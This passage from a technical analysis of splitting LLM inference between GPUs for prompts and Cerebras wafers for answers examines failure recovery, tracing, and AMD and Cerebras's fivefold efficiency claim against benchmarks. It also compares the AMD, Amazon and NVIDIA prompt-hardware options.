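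In tests with GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5.2, Crossflow produced an average of 16.2% more output than a fixed split, and up to 43.4% more under heavy load. In one GPT-OSS-120B test, a fixed split with nine servers produced 8.3% less output than Crossflow with six. On the coding trace, Crossflow cut the delay between tokens by 19% to 30% for GPT-OSS-120B but raised it by 21% to 34% for GLM-5.2. A rise of that size would be a serious drawback for a service whose main attraction is speed.

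The potential gain for a badly balanced wafer service is larger. With two GPUs per replica and agent traffic, the wafers were 90% idle at 33 requests per second. If the 20 wafers could process prompts at a quarter of their peak arithmetic rate, they would handle about 1.2 million prompt tokens per second. Spending about half their time on prompts would raise the service to roughly 160 requests per second. That is still only half of what 20 GPUs would allow, and it assumes there is enough SRAM for the extra work. Cerebras hasn't said whether its decode engine accepts prompts in the split service, but Zheng mentioned keeping capacity interchangeable as a design question.

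Xu and colleagues suggest buying enough prefill capacity for the median load and enough decode capacity for the 95th percentile or higher, then using spare decode capacity for prefill. They estimate that this reduces idle capacity from 11–18% to 6–7.4%.

With wafers, it is probably better to do the opposite and size the GPU pool for heavy prompt traffic, because idle wafers waste much more than idle GPUs. At the rack power given earlier, 20 GPUs draw about 68 kilowatts, while the 20 wafers they supply draw about 500. The surplus GPUs can do other work in quiet periods. NVIDIA advertises this flexibility for its version, and it doesn't seem specific to NVIDIA's chips.

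Traffic that varies too much for any fixed ratio can still go to wafer-only systems, which don't need one. Cerebras expects most Amazon customers to want access to both wafer-only systems and systems that split the work.

### Failures during generation

When a machine fails during generation, users see an answer stop partway through. The number of users affected depends on which machine it was.

A failed GPU mostly affects prompts that haven't produced an answer yet. In Crossflow, if a prompt running on a decode machine fails before its first token, the scheduler releases the reserved capacity and sends the request back to the prefill pool, so the user only waits longer.

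A failed wafer is worse because every answer in the replica passes through all 20 wafers. All 100 answers stop at once, and each loses the part of its cache that was on the failed wafer. GPU systems have a milder version of this problem. *LUMEN* (2026) notes that the failure of one GPU disables its whole worker.

The usual remedy is to recompute the lost cache, according to *GhostServe* (2026). The service still has the prompt and the part of the answer already sent. The GPUs can process both as one long prompt, and another replica can continue from the next token. For the coding agent, 100 interrupted requests contain about 3.9 million tokens, and processing them would occupy all 20 GPUs for 2.4 seconds. New prompts would have to wait, so users whose answers weren't on the failed replica would notice a delay too.

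Recovery is much faster if the service keeps a copy of each prompt's cache in the GPU servers until the answer is finished. The GPUs then reprocess only the partial answers, about 15,000 tokens in all, which takes around 10 milliseconds. Resending the caches takes another 0.3 seconds over one 400-gigabit link per GPU. vLLM's read mode frees the GPU memory as soon as the transfer finishes, so the operator would have to copy the cache to cheaper storage first.

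Recovery is harder with reasoning traffic because partial answers average 5,000 tokens and the balance condition calls for very few GPUs. Two GPUs take about three seconds to reprocess 100 of these answers.

The service could instead back up the cache as the answer grows. *Towards Resiliency in Large Language Model Serving with KevlarFlow* (2026) reports negligible overhead from copying caches between GPU machines in the background. GhostServe saves space by storing parity data instead of full copies, and can rebuild missing pieces from that data. On the wafers, each new token adds about 3.5 kilobytes of cache per wafer, so a replica generating 100,000 tokens per second would send 0.35 gigabytes per second from each wafer, or 0.2% of the bandwidth of a CS-3's outside connection.

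All of these methods need another replica with free space. An operator with four replicas has to keep a quarter of each free to absorb the loss of one, and an operator with a single replica has nowhere to send the work.

*Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) describes how Huawei changed the way it recovers from failures. At first, it restarted the whole cluster after any failure, so losing one prefill machine also stopped decode. It then gave each pool its own recovery process. Later it let a damaged decode group continue on fewer chips, though some requests were lost. Cerebras can't easily do the same, because losing a wafer means losing the layers it holds. A spare wafer would have to load those layers before the replica could resume. Reading 25 GB of weights through a CS-3's connection takes only 0.17 seconds, but Xu and colleagues found that on GPUs,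 loading weights was a small part of a restart that took minutes.

Physical repairs take even longer. Xie and colleagues report that Cerebras is working to make wafer trays easier to replace in data centres, and on error recovery and redundancy between trays.

### Tracing a slow request

Users sometimes complain about slow requests while the dashboards for both pools look normal. A GPU may have discarded a cache, after which the scheduler sent the session elsewhere and the larger transfer delayed the answer. *From Inference Engine to Inference Control Plane* points out that a 95th-percentile delay for the whole service can't reveal such a chain of events.

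The remedy is to give each request an identifier and record when it enters and leaves each stage. The open-source serving project llm-d does this with OpenTelemetry, a common standard for such records. Its traces cover the gateway, the choice of machine, the cache path, the proxy between prefill and decode, and the model server. If the split service sends the first token directly from the GPUs, a trace can separate these causes:

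| Stage that takes too long | What the user sees | Likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a GPU | Late first token | Too few GPUs; a burst of long prompts |
| Prefill | Late first token | A cache miss that forces the GPUs to reread the history |
| Cache transfer | Pause after the first token | A congested link; a session that moved to a new replica |
| Waiting for SRAM | Pause after the first token | Too few wafers; unusually long contexts |
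| Generation | Slow stream | Too many requests per group; a slow wafer |

Collecting these records is harder across two kinds of hardware. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) finds that traces of language-model services often stop at the boundary of the inference software. *LatencyPrism* (2026) reports that existing tools show one machine at a time and can't start a synchronised trace across a cluster. In the AMD–Cerebras service, the identifier has to pass through KV Portal to the decode engine, both Cerebras software. A partner using the decode-only kit would depend on Cerebras for records from that side. Talpade doesn't mention tracing.

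The GPU and wafer clocks also have to be closely synchronized. When the GPUs send the cache layer by layer, the visible part of the transfer can take less than a millisecond, and the wafers produce a token every millisecond. If the clocks differ by 5 milliseconds, a trace could show the first wafer-generated token appearing before the cache arrived.

*LatencyPrism* warns that recording too much can slow the service. Recording one event per token would produce 100,000 events per second from each replica, while one record per stage would produce fewer than 2,000 for the coding agent. The operator could then save token-by-token detail for a small sample of requests.

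## Checking the claimed gains in throughput and latency

AMD and Cerebras have published two figures for the gain from splitting inference between GPUs and wafers, a projection in July and a measurement in November. Both show a fivefold improvement in throughput per unit of power over a wafer-only configuration.

| | July 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed gain | "Up to" 5 times | 5 times |
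| Method | Modelling by AMD and Cerebras | Measurement by Cerebras on a live service |
| Language model | Kimi 2.6, 1 trillion parameters | GPT-OSS-120B, about 120 billion parameters |
| Hardware for prompts | Helios | Instinct GPUs, generation undisclosed |
| Hardware for answers | Wafer-Scale Engine, generation undisclosed | CS-3 |
| Unit | Tokens per second per kilowatt | Throughput per megawatt, as a multiple of the baseline |
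| Baseline | Wafers alone | The same endpoint before the split, on CS-3 systems alone |
| Generation speed | "Comparable" in both configurations | No loss |

AMD describes the July method in a single footnote to its press release. The footnote omits the lengths of the prompts and answers, the amount of cache reuse, the precision of the arithmetic and the generation speed at which the companies compared the two configurations. "Up to" usually means the best of several cases, but the footnote doesn't list any others.

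Talpade's November account also reports only a ratio. Its chart sets the wafer-only service at 1 and shows the split service at about 5, but gives no figures in tokens per second or megawatts.

The November result agrees with the July projection but doesn't confirm it, because the language model was about an eighth of the size, the GPUs may have been different, and real users chose the prompts. To check the projection, the companies would have to apply the same method to the November hardware and traffic and see whether it predicts a fivefold gain. Cerebras had given the same fivefold figure in March for its planned service with Amazon.

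### Five times what?

Neither figure shows a fivefold advantage over GPUs. SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras and AMD partner to build the world’s fastest disaggregated AI inference* (2026) obscures the baseline by describing the gain as "compared to existing solutions", which a reader would naturally take to include NVIDIA's racks.

TechRadar's *Nvidia paid $20 billion for SRAM decode* identifies the baseline and notes that there is no comparison with an NVIDIA rack, but it describes the modelled figure as the result of internal testing. It also argues that Kimi 2.6 is close to the worst case for wafers alone, because the weights need more than a dozen wafers, while one Helios rack could hold them about sixty times over. Two facts weaken this argument. The split service also needs those wafers, because decode uses the whole model, and Cerebras reported the same multiple for GPT-OSS-120B, which fits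 on three wafers.

A comparison with GPUs would depend heavily on the speed chosen for the test. In SemiAnalysis's benchmark, Xie and colleagues found that NVIDIA's GB300 rack system produced 20 times as much output per GPU as the older H100 at 40 tokens per second per user, and 100 times as much at 120. An ordinary GPU service can't compete with the wafers at 1,000 tokens per second per user, but it would probably beat them on throughput per megawatt at 50. The July footnote doesn't specify the speed at its "comparable interactivity point", so even the ratio between the two Cerebras configurations might be different at another speed.

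The unit also changed as the claim was repeated. AMD's footnote uses tokens per second per kilowatt. On the August earnings call, according to 杨, Cerebras spoke of five times the throughput at the same speed, and Feldman said this would increase revenue per system. The gain per Cerebras system is larger than the gain per kilowatt because the per-system figure excludes the power that the GPUs use.

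### What a fivefold gain requires

A megawatt is a million joules per second, so throughput per megawatt measures tokens per joule. For the same mix of requests, cutting the energy per request to a fifth raises throughput per megawatt fivefold.

Let the wafer-only energy for an average request be 1. Prefill accounts for a share f of it, and decode for the remaining 1 − f. After the split, the wafers still spend 1 − f on decode, but the GPUs do the prefill for an amount g, in the same units. The gain is therefore:

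1 ÷ ((1 − f) + g)

With f = 0.85 and g = 0.05, each request uses 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20 of the original energy, so the gain is 5.

| Prefill's share of wafer-only energy (f) | Gain if g = 0 | Gain if g = 0.05 | Gain if g = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 70% | 3.3 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| 85% | 6.7 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 10.0 | 6.7 | 5.0 |

The column for g = 0 matches the gain per wafer worked out earlier. If prefill takes half the energy, the gain can't exceed 2, however efficient the GPUs are. A gain of 5 requires f = 0.8 + g.

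The GPUs also have to be much more efficient than the wafers at prefill. If a GPU uses 1/r of the energy that a wafer uses for the same prompt, then g = f/r. The gain grows as f rises, but it would reach only r even if the service did nothing but read prompts. A fivefold gain therefore requires the GPUs to process prompts with less than a fifth of the wafers' energy.

Whether Helios meets that condition depends on the precision of its arithmetic. By the peak figures given earlier, a Helios rack performs about 2.4 times as many operations per joule as a WSE-3 at 16 bits, 9 times as many at 8 bits and 19 times as many at 4 bits. If both machines reach the same fraction of their peak, no mix of traffic could give more than 2.4 times the throughput per megawatt at 16 bits. A fivefold gain would require f to be 90% at 8 bits or 84% at 4 bits. So the July projection probably assumes either that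 the GPUs use low-precision arithmetic or that, when processing prompts, wafers fall much further below their peak than GPUs do.

### Which requests would produce it

Dividing power by the illustrative rates from the previous section gives the energy per token. Twenty wafers draw about 500 kilowatts. If they can process 1.2 million prompt tokens per second, each takes about 0.42 joules, and if they can instead generate 100,000 answer tokens per second, each takes about 5 joules. An MI455X's share of a rack's power is about 3.4 kilowatts, so at 80,000 prompt tokens per second it uses about 0.043 joules per prompt token, roughly a tenth as much as the wafers.

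| Request | Prompt on wafers | Prompt on GPUs | Answer on wafers | f | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000-token prompt, 300-token answer | 12.5 kJ | 1.3 kJ | 1.5 kJ | 89% | 5.0 |
| Coding agent, no cache reuse (39,000 and 300) | 16.3 kJ | 1.7 kJ | 1.5 kJ | 92% | 5.6 |
| Coding agent, with cache reuse (4,800 and 300) | 2.0 kJ | 0.2 kJ | 1.5 kJ | 57% | 2.1 |
| Reasoning task (500 and 10,000) | 0.2 kJ | 0.02 kJ | 50 kJ | 0.4% | 1.0 |

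A fivefold gain is therefore plausible for long, uncached prompts with short answers. For the same coding agent with a working cache, the gain falls to about twofold, because cache reuse saves far more energy in the wafer-only service than in the split service. It cuts the energy per call from 17.8 kilojoules to 3.5 in the wafer-only service, and from 3.2 to 1.7 in the split service. A vendor who compared the two configurations with caching turned off would report a much larger gain than most agent operators would see.

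These results are sensitive to the energy needed for each answer token, the least certain of the three inputs. If the same wafers could generate 200,000 tokens per second instead of 100,000, each answer token would take 2.5 joules, and the gain for the agent with caching would rise from 2.1 to 2.9.

The same method gives a rough estimate for GPUs alone. If a Helios rack drew 245 kilowatts while writing answers for 1,000 users at 100 tokens per second each, each answer token would take about 2.5 joules. The request with a 30,000-token prompt would then take 2.0 kilojoules on GPUs alone, compared with 2.8 on the split service and 14 on wafers alone. In this example the GPUs use the least energy, and the split service writes each answer ten times as fast. More accurate GPU figures could shift the comparison either way, but the split service could achieve a fivefold gain over wafers alone without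 any gain over GPUs alone.

The speed advantage may also narrow. In their August analysis, Xie and colleagues describe TileRT, NVIDIA software that lets GPU clusters trade throughput for higher speed per user. They consider it the most interesting GPU setup to compare with wafers.

### Effects the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the wafers use the same energy per answer token before and after the split. In practice, that energy might fall, because the freed SRAM allows the larger groups of requests that Chieng describes. If the energy per answer token fell by a factor b, the gain would be:

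1 ÷ ((1 − f)/b + g)

With f = 0.7 and g = 0.05, the original formula gives 2.9. If decode also became twice as efficient, the gain would be 5. So the November result doesn't prove that prefill used more than 80% of the wafers' energy.

Larger groups normally slow each answer, but Talpade reports no loss of speed. One possible explanation is that the extra requests filled pipeline stages that had been idle. Another is that each answer became faster once prompts stopped interrupting the wafers, and Cerebras used that gain to serve more users at the old speed.

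Other effects would reduce the gain. The formula counts only the energy that GPUs need while they are busy, but an operator has to keep some GPUs in reserve for bursts of prompts. If this reserve doubles the GPU pool's energy use from the minimum, g rises from 0.05 to 0.10, and the gain at f = 0.85 falls from 5 to 4. The network between the pools also uses power. So do the host processors and the servers that store idle caches, although a wafer-only service needs some of these too.

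Splitting the work could also save cooling power. The CS-3 needs water at about 21°C, according to Xie and colleagues, and Cerebras's Oklahoma data centre has a 6,000-ton chiller plant to supply it. NVIDIA's comparable GPU racks accept water at up to 45°C, so their operators can run without chillers for more of the year. If Helios is similar, the gain from moving work from wafers to GPUs would be slightly larger when measured at the building's electricity meter than at the racks. Neither company says where it measured or modelled the power.

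### What is known about latency

According to both claims, the split service serves more users while keeping the wafers' generation speed. Any time saved for a user therefore has to come from a shorter wait before the answer starts.

Neither company has published the combined system's time to first token, tail latency (the delay for the slowest few per cent of requests) or absolute throughput, or the mix of prompts. In March, four months before the AMD partnership, Cerebras wrote that "research" shows up to a 4.5-fold improvement in 95th-percentile latency for agents when prefill and decode run separately. It didn't name the research, and the statement was about splitting in general. In its December announcement, NVIDIA promised that agents will "respond sooner" but gave no figures. Voltgrid News noted that the announcement came without benchmarks or power figures.

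Outside testers can measure how quickly an endpoint responds, and Artificial Analysis has tested Cerebras's GPT-OSS-120B service since OpenAI released the model in August 2025. At launch, Cerebras quoted the firm's results as 2,700 tokens per second and 0.28 seconds to the first token. Two later sets of the firm's results, both from before the split, used prompts of 10,000 tokens. The older set, in *gpt-oss-120b (high) Benchmarking und Analyse von API-Anbietern*, lists 1,851 tokens per second and 0.49 seconds to the first token. The newer set, in *gpt-oss-120b (High) APIプロバイダーのベンチマークと分析*, lists 1,748 tokens per second and 0.36 seconds.

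The newer results also show that the split could save little time on such a request. GPT-OSS-120B is a reasoning model, so it writes a hidden chain of thought before its answer.

| Part of the response | Time |
|---|---|
| Wait for the first token | 0.36 s |
| Thinking | 1.14 s |
| Writing a 500-token answer | 0.29 s |
| Total | 1.79 s |

Even if GPUs processed the prompt and delivered the cache instantly, the total time would fall only to 1.43 seconds, a saving of a fifth. The wait for the first token includes the trip across the internet, so the actual saving would be smaller. A handoff that added 50 milliseconds would add less than 3% to the total time. Users with longer prompts or lower reasoning effort have more to gain or lose.

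Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* gives a third set of results, with 2.24 seconds to the first answer token, after any thinking. The earlier sets gave about 1.5 to 1.6 seconds. The increase is not evidence that the split slowed responses, because the only date given with the third set is 26 October, before the switch, and the firm had also changed its test. It now averages results from single prompts and multi-step agent sessions, and its definition of output speed now includes the wait for the first token. Readings of the same endpoint also vary within the firm's overview of Cerebras, which gives the delay as 1.76 seconds in one part and 2.39 in another.

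The speed readings also varied before the split. The set that lists 1,748 tokens per second in its table lists 1,647 in its summary. A 5% loss in generation speed would be hard to detect against that variation, so the outside tests can neither confirm nor refute Talpade's statement that there was no loss.

Artificial Analysis' benchmark figures can't show tail latency. According to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm takes the median of each run's samples and averages the medians over five days. If one request in 20 waited ten times as long as usual, the median would barely change.

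Artificial Analysis also tests whether each provider's version of a model answers as accurately as a reference version. Accuracy matters here because the energy gain depends heavily on low-precision arithmetic. Cerebras's endpoint scored 87% of the reference in the earlier results and 92% in the third set. These scores can't show whether the split affected accuracy, because the third set may predate the switch and Artificial Analysis also revised this test between the two scores.

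None of these tests measures the combined system's throughput per megawatt, which is the main claim. An outside tester can time a response but can't see how much power the data centre used to produce it, and no independent measurement has appeared.

### One Saturday afternoon

The November measurement used paying customers' traffic on a live service and compared the same endpoint before and after the change, which avoids many of the choices that can inflate synthetic benchmark results. But the chart covers only four and a quarter hours, from 14:15 to 18:30 on Saturday 14 November, including the wafer-only period. Companies probably send fewer requests on a Saturday than on a working day.

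A few hours may not be representative, because the ratio of prompt tokens to answer tokens varied widely within a day in the coding traffic that Meta's researchers studied. A shared endpoint with many customers should be steadier, but the gain depends so strongly on the ratio that even a moderate change would matter. For example, if users active after the switch happened to get longer answers, the service would have produced more answer tokens per joule without any improvement in the hardware.

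The more serious problem is that the chart shows the traffic the service handled, which may be less than it could have handled. When customers send fewer requests than the machines can serve, throughput depends on the customers. The result is:

measured gain = gain in capacity per megawatt × (utilisation after ÷ utilisation before)

Suppose ten CS-3 systems were running at 40% of capacity. Cerebras then enabled the split, which multiplied capacity per megawatt by 2.5, and moved the same traffic onto equipment that drew as much power as two CS-3s. That equipment would run at 80% of capacity. The service would handle the same number of tokens with a fifth of the power, so the chart would show a fivefold gain, made up of a factor of 2.5 from the split and a factor of 2 from higher utilization.

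The chart could also understate the gain. If the split raised capacity eightfold but customers had only five times as many requests to send, the chart would again show a fivefold gain. Talpade doesn't say whether Cerebras served five times the traffic with the same power, the same traffic with a fifth of the power, or something in between.

The fivefold figure is much more convincing if the endpoint was already full before the switch. Cerebras describes demand for its service as insatiable, and a shared endpoint with usage limits could well have had customers waiting for more capacity. The third set of results from Artificial Analysis is slight evidence against this, since only 0.7% of requests to the endpoint failed, including those that hit a usage limit or timed out. If those requests were made before the switch, the service was probably not badly overloaded, though a benchmarking firm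 may have a higher usage limit than ordinary customers.

The ratio of prompt tokens to output tokens provides another check. In the earlier test with 10,000-token prompts, the model produced about 2,500 tokens of thinking and answer. If a wafer used as little energy on an output token as on a prompt token, prefill would take 80% of the energy, and the gain would reach 5 only if the GPUs used no power. Output tokens probably take more energy than that, so the gain would be smaller. The traffic on 14 November must therefore have had longer prompts or shorter outputs than this test, or some of the gain came from larger batches or fuller machines.

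A real improvement is still the most likely explanation. We would expect one from the hardware figures, and utilisation and traffic alone would produce a fivefold change only in an unusual combination of circumstances. But the fivefold figure comes from one service on one afternoon, and an operator with different traffic could easily see a twofold gain instead.

### What a buyer should measure

A buyer can avoid most of these problems by fixing the quality of service first and then measuring how much traffic each configuration can handle. Artificial Analysis already tests hardware this way. Its *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* describes a benchmark that replays real coding sessions and keeps every simulated agent active throughout, so that the test also puts the cache and the scheduler under load. The benchmark sets a minimum for the 25th-percentile output speed, which three-quarters of requests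 must exceed, and a maximum for the 95th-percentile time to first token. The result is the number of agents a system can support within those limits.

Dividing that number by the power drawn would be a fair test of the fivefold claim. But the benchmark's launch targets were much too low for wafers. The first tier for the large model DeepSeek V4 Pro is 20 tokens per second, so a buyer paying for speed would need to set a minimum closer to 1,000.

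The results also depend on how the test sends requests. In SemiAnalysis's agent benchmark, each simulated user waits for one answer before sending the next request. According to SemiAnalysis's *AgentX v1.0 methodology*, faster systems therefore complete more requests and may get a slightly different mix of work. To give two configurations exactly the same requests, a buyer can also replay a recorded log at fixed times. SemiAnalysis's *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* lists cache reuse, concurrency and cost alongside latency and throughput as things to measure.

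For the service from AMD and Cerebras, the buyer should ask for these results on its own traffic:

| Measurement | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Answer tokens per second, and power in kilowatts, as absolute figures | Allows a comparison with GPUs and other suppliers |
| Power for GPUs, wafers, hosts, network and cooling, listed separately | Shows whether the total leaves anything out |
| Utilisation of each pool, and the number of rejected or queued requests | Separates a gain in capacity from a change in demand |
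| Uncached prompt tokens and answer tokens per request | Determines most of the gain |
| Time to first token at the median, 95th and 99th percentiles | Shows waits for GPUs that an average hides |
| Delay between the first and second tokens | Reveals a slow handoff if the GPUs send the first token themselves |
| Generation speed at the 25th percentile and the median | Tests the claim that speed is unchanged |
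| Accuracy against a reference version of the model | Detects harm from low-precision arithmetic or cache conversion |

The buyer should get all of these for three configurations: wafers alone, the split service and GPUs alone. The wafer-only system needs the same caching as the split one and should be tuned as carefully, or the comparison will exaggerate the gain from splitting. The GPU-only system should run at several speeds, including the fastest it can sustain, because some of the buyer's users may not need 1,000 tokens per second.

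The test should last at least a full working week. If the supplier can test only on a live endpoint, as Cerebras did, it could switch the split on and off several times at different hours while keeping the installed power constant. If the gain appears whenever the split is on and only then, a change in customers' requests is unlikely to have caused it.

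## When to split the work, and with which prompt hardware

The fivefold figures compare the split service with wafers alone. A buyer also has to consider GPUs alone, which may be the better choice if users don't need very fast answers.

### GPUs alone, wafers alone or both

The table uses the same illustrative rates as the earlier energy estimates. GPUs generate 100 tokens per second for each user, and wafers generate 1,000.

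| Request | Prompt and answer tokens | GPUs alone | Wafers alone | Split | Time to write the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat | 500 and 300 | 0.8 kJ | 1.7 kJ | 1.5 kJ | 3 s on GPUs, 0.3 s on wafers |
| Coding agent, with cache reuse | 4,800 and 300 | 0.9 kJ | 3.5 kJ | 1.7 kJ | 3 s on GPUs, 0.3 s on wafers |
| Question about a long document | 30,000 and 300 | 2.0 kJ | 14 kJ | 2.8 kJ | 3 s on GPUs, 0.3 s on wafers |
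| Reasoning task | 500 and 10,000 | 25 kJ | 50 kJ | 50 kJ | 100 s on GPUs, 10 s on wafers |

On these figures, GPUs alone use the least energy for every request. The split uses 1.4 times as much for the long document and about twice as much for the others, but it generates the answer ten times as fast. Wafers alone nearly match the split on short prompts but do much worse on long ones.

The choice depends first on how much speed is worth to the customer. In *AWS Rises to the Agentic AI Moment With Cerebras Integration*, an analysis for the research firm Futurum, Burke (2026) reported that Anthropic charged six times the usual price for twice the speed and still ran short of capacity. At prices like that, doubling the energy per answer is a minor cost. GPUs alone make more sense for work that runs overnight, such as summarising an archive, because nobody is waiting for the result.

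Agents fall in between. Cerebras gives the example of a ten-step agent that takes over 30 seconds at 50 tokens per second and under 3 seconds at 1,200. Those times include only token generation. If each step also runs a two-second software test, the totals are about 50 and 21 seconds, so generating tokens 24 times as fast makes the agent only 2.4 times as fast. A buyer should therefore time the whole task before paying for faster generation.

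It is also unclear how much prompt processing coding agents need. Cerebras told Burke that it considers them prefill-heavy because their prompts are long. When it announced the Amazon partnership, however, it stressed that agentic coding generates about 15 times as many tokens per query as chat. Both can be true, but long prompts call for more GPUs, while long outputs call for more wafers.

An operator who already owns GPUs can first try the cheaper option of separating prefill from decode on those GPUs. Cloudflare's *Building the foundation for running extra-large language models* reports that when the company did this for its hosted models, the 90th-percentile time per token fell from about 100 milliseconds to between 20 and 30 with the same number of GPUs. Older GPUs can handle one of the stages. Lockwood's technical notes on AI infrastructure describe how Microsoft's Splitwise used NVIDIA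 H100s for prefill and older A100s for decode, which gave higher throughput at lower cost than using H100s for both. At 20 to 30 milliseconds per token, Cloudflare's models still generate only 33 to 50 tokens per second, so this option doesn't replace wafers for users who need 1,000.

### When traffic is too low to split

The trillion-parameter model needs 20 wafers no matter how few requests arrive. SemiAnalysis's estimate of more than $20 million for about 40 systems implies at least $10 million for 20. Spread over five years, that is $228 an hour, and electricity at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour adds $40 an hour. If the wafers generate 100,000 tokens per second around the clock, they cost about 74 cents per million tokens. At a tenth of that traffic, they cost about $7.40 per million. Low traffic also raises the cost per token on GPUs, but the minimum hardware is smaller because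 two MI455Xs can hold the model.

Suppose a buyer has already decided on wafers. Whether to add GPUs then depends on how close the wafers are to their limit:

| Request | Requests per second, wafers alone | Requests per second, split | GPUs needed for the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat | 290 | 333 | about 2 |
| Coding agent, with cache reuse | 140 | 333 | 20 |
| Question about a long document | 36 | 333 | 125 |
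| Reasoning task | 10 | 10 | under 1 |

Below 140 agent calls per second, the 20 wafers can handle all the work, and GPUs would only add unused capacity. Above that rate, the operator can buy another 20 wafers, which draw 500 kilowatts, or 20 GPUs, which draw 68 kilowatts. The GPUs are clearly the better purchase for agent calls, but they add only 14% to capacity for short chats and almost nothing for reasoning tasks.

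Splitting also makes the service harder to run. Zheng acknowledged in her abstract for QCon San Francisco that it turns inference into "a fundamentally distributed systems problem". Cerebras recommends the split for large, stable workloads even in the announcement meant to promote it, so that advice deserves some weight.

A customer with little traffic can avoid most of these costs by renting access to a shared endpoint. The endpoint combines many customers' requests, so the wafers stay busy even if each customer sends only a few. The provider also balances the pools.

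### Three suppliers for the prompt half

Cerebras now has agreements with three companies whose chips can process prompts for its wafers.

| | AMD Instinct | Amazon Trainium | NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 23 July 2026 | 13 March 2026 | 1 December 2026 |
| Network | RDMA, probably over Ethernet | Elastic Fabric Adapter | RDMA over Ethernet |
| Software that routes requests | Not named | Run by Amazon | NVIDIA Dynamo |
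| Where customers get it | Cerebras Cloud; partners' data centres | Amazon Bedrock only | Cerebras Cloud; customers' data centres |
| Status | In production | AWS had early access in November | First customer deployments begun |
| Evidence for the gain | Fivefold, modelled and then measured on one endpoint | Fivefold, expected | No figures |

The Amazon version is the easiest to adopt and gives the customer the least control. Amazon (2026) offers it only through Bedrock, its service for running AI models. Burke describes it as a premium tier that needs no new type of server and no separate programming interface. Amazon decides how many Trainium chips to run for each wafer and can adjust the number across its data centres as traffic changes. Customers can use only the models Amazon offers, which will include open-weight models and its own Nova family.

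Amazon's network needs slightly different software from the other two. Elastic Fabric Adapter delivers data reliably but can deliver it out of order, whereas standard RDMA connections preserve the order. The receiving software therefore has to count the pieces of a cache before decode starts, because the last piece sent can arrive before others.

Amazon would also need many more chips. Burke lists 144 GB of memory and 2.5 petaflops for a Trainium3 server, but those are the figures for a single chip. If the 2.5 petaflops refers to 8-bit arithmetic, an MI455X is eight times as fast, and the coding agent would need about 160 Trainium3 chips instead of 20 GPUs. The higher chip count doesn't make Trainium a worse choice, because Amazon builds the chips for itself and cares about cost and power per prompt, which neither Amazon nor Cerebras has published.

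The fivefold figure for Trainium was an expectation, and Cerebras expressed it as capacity "in the same hardware footprint" instead of per megawatt. Getting the same number with two quite different prompt processors is suspicious. One innocent explanation is that the number mostly reflects the wafer time that prompts used to take up, which is the same whichever chip takes them over. But the prompt chips use different amounts of power, so the gain per megawatt should vary by supplier.

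Amazon has moved slowly. In March it promised a launch "in the next couple of months", and Burke reported that it would come in the second half of 2026. In mid-November, Talpade still listed Amazon Web Services as an early-access partner.

NVIDIA's version is the most fully specified. The companies have named the network, the software that routes requests, and the rack, which holds 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs. The software, Dynamo, is open source, according to *Nvidia and Cerebras Team Up to Split AI Inference in Two* (Faisal, 2026).

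GeekRadar reports that customers have begun installing it in their own data centres, and that the companies expect it on Cerebras Cloud by the end of 2026. An operator choosing in December 2026 has measured results only for AMD, but more technical detail for NVIDIA.

### What the NVIDIA agreement means for AMD

AMD was never Cerebras's only partner, since the Amazon agreement came first. But NVIDIA competes with AMD more directly than Amazon does, because it also sells GPU racks that data-centre operators can pair with wafers. NVIDIA calls its agreement with Cerebras multiyear, and its 2027 roadmap pairs its next rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, with Cerebras's CS-4 and CS-5. The two companies are also exploring closer links between their hardware. The News International's *NVIDIA and Cerebras team up on disaggregated AI inference for agents* (2026) reports that they didn't disclose the financial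 terms.

Cerebras designed its product so that the prompt hardware can be replaced without replacing the Cerebras hardware, but not the reverse. In March, Cerebras wrote that splitting inference would let different chips compete at each stage and weaken NVIDIA's dominance. Nine months later, NVIDIA is among the chipmakers competing for the prompt stage. AMD will have to win that business on price, delivery dates and prompts processed per kilowatt.

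The racks that will compete in 2027 have fairly similar published specifications. NVIDIA lists up to 3,600 petaflops of 4-bit arithmetic and 20.7 TB of memory for the Vera Rubin NVL72, compared with 2,900 petaflops and 31 TB for Helios. NVIDIA's extra arithmetic is more useful for prefill than AMD's extra memory, because the trillion-parameter model needs only 500 GB for its weights. Neither company has published how fast its rack processes long prompts for a Cerebras system.

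The direct effect on AMD's sales should be small. Suppose Cerebras extends the split to 200 megawatts, the low end of the "hundreds" it plans by the end of 2027. GPUs would draw about 12% of the power, or 24 megawatts, for the coding agent and 46%, or 92 megawatts, for questions about long documents. Even if AMD supplied all the GPUs, that would be 1% to 5% of the 2 gigawatts it has agreed to provide for Anthropic.

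AMD has more to lose than NVIDIA in the market for very fast answers because it relies on Cerebras for SRAM-based decode. NVIDIA has a second option in technology from the chip startup Groq. TechRadar reports that NVIDIA paid $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence to that technology, though Cerebras describes the deal as an acquisition. If Cerebras came to favour NVIDIA's GPUs, AMD would have no comparable machine to offer.

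### NVIDIA's Rubin CPX and Groq systems

NVIDIA first tried specialising the prompt hardware with Rubin CPX, a GPU meant only for prefill, which it announced in September 2025. The chip replaced HBM with 128 GB of GDDR7, the cheaper and slower memory used in graphics cards. Patel, Nishball and Chen (2025) argued in *Another Giant Leap* that split serving could reach its full potential only with hardware specialised for each stage. Tom's Hardware notes that AMD and Cerebras reverse NVIDIA's plan by using an ordinary GPU for the prompt and a specialised chip for the answer.

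By March 2026, NVIDIA had dropped Rubin CPX from its presentations and put Groq's chips in its place, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap* (2026). ServeTheHome reported that NVIDIA representatives said the company was concentrating on decode.

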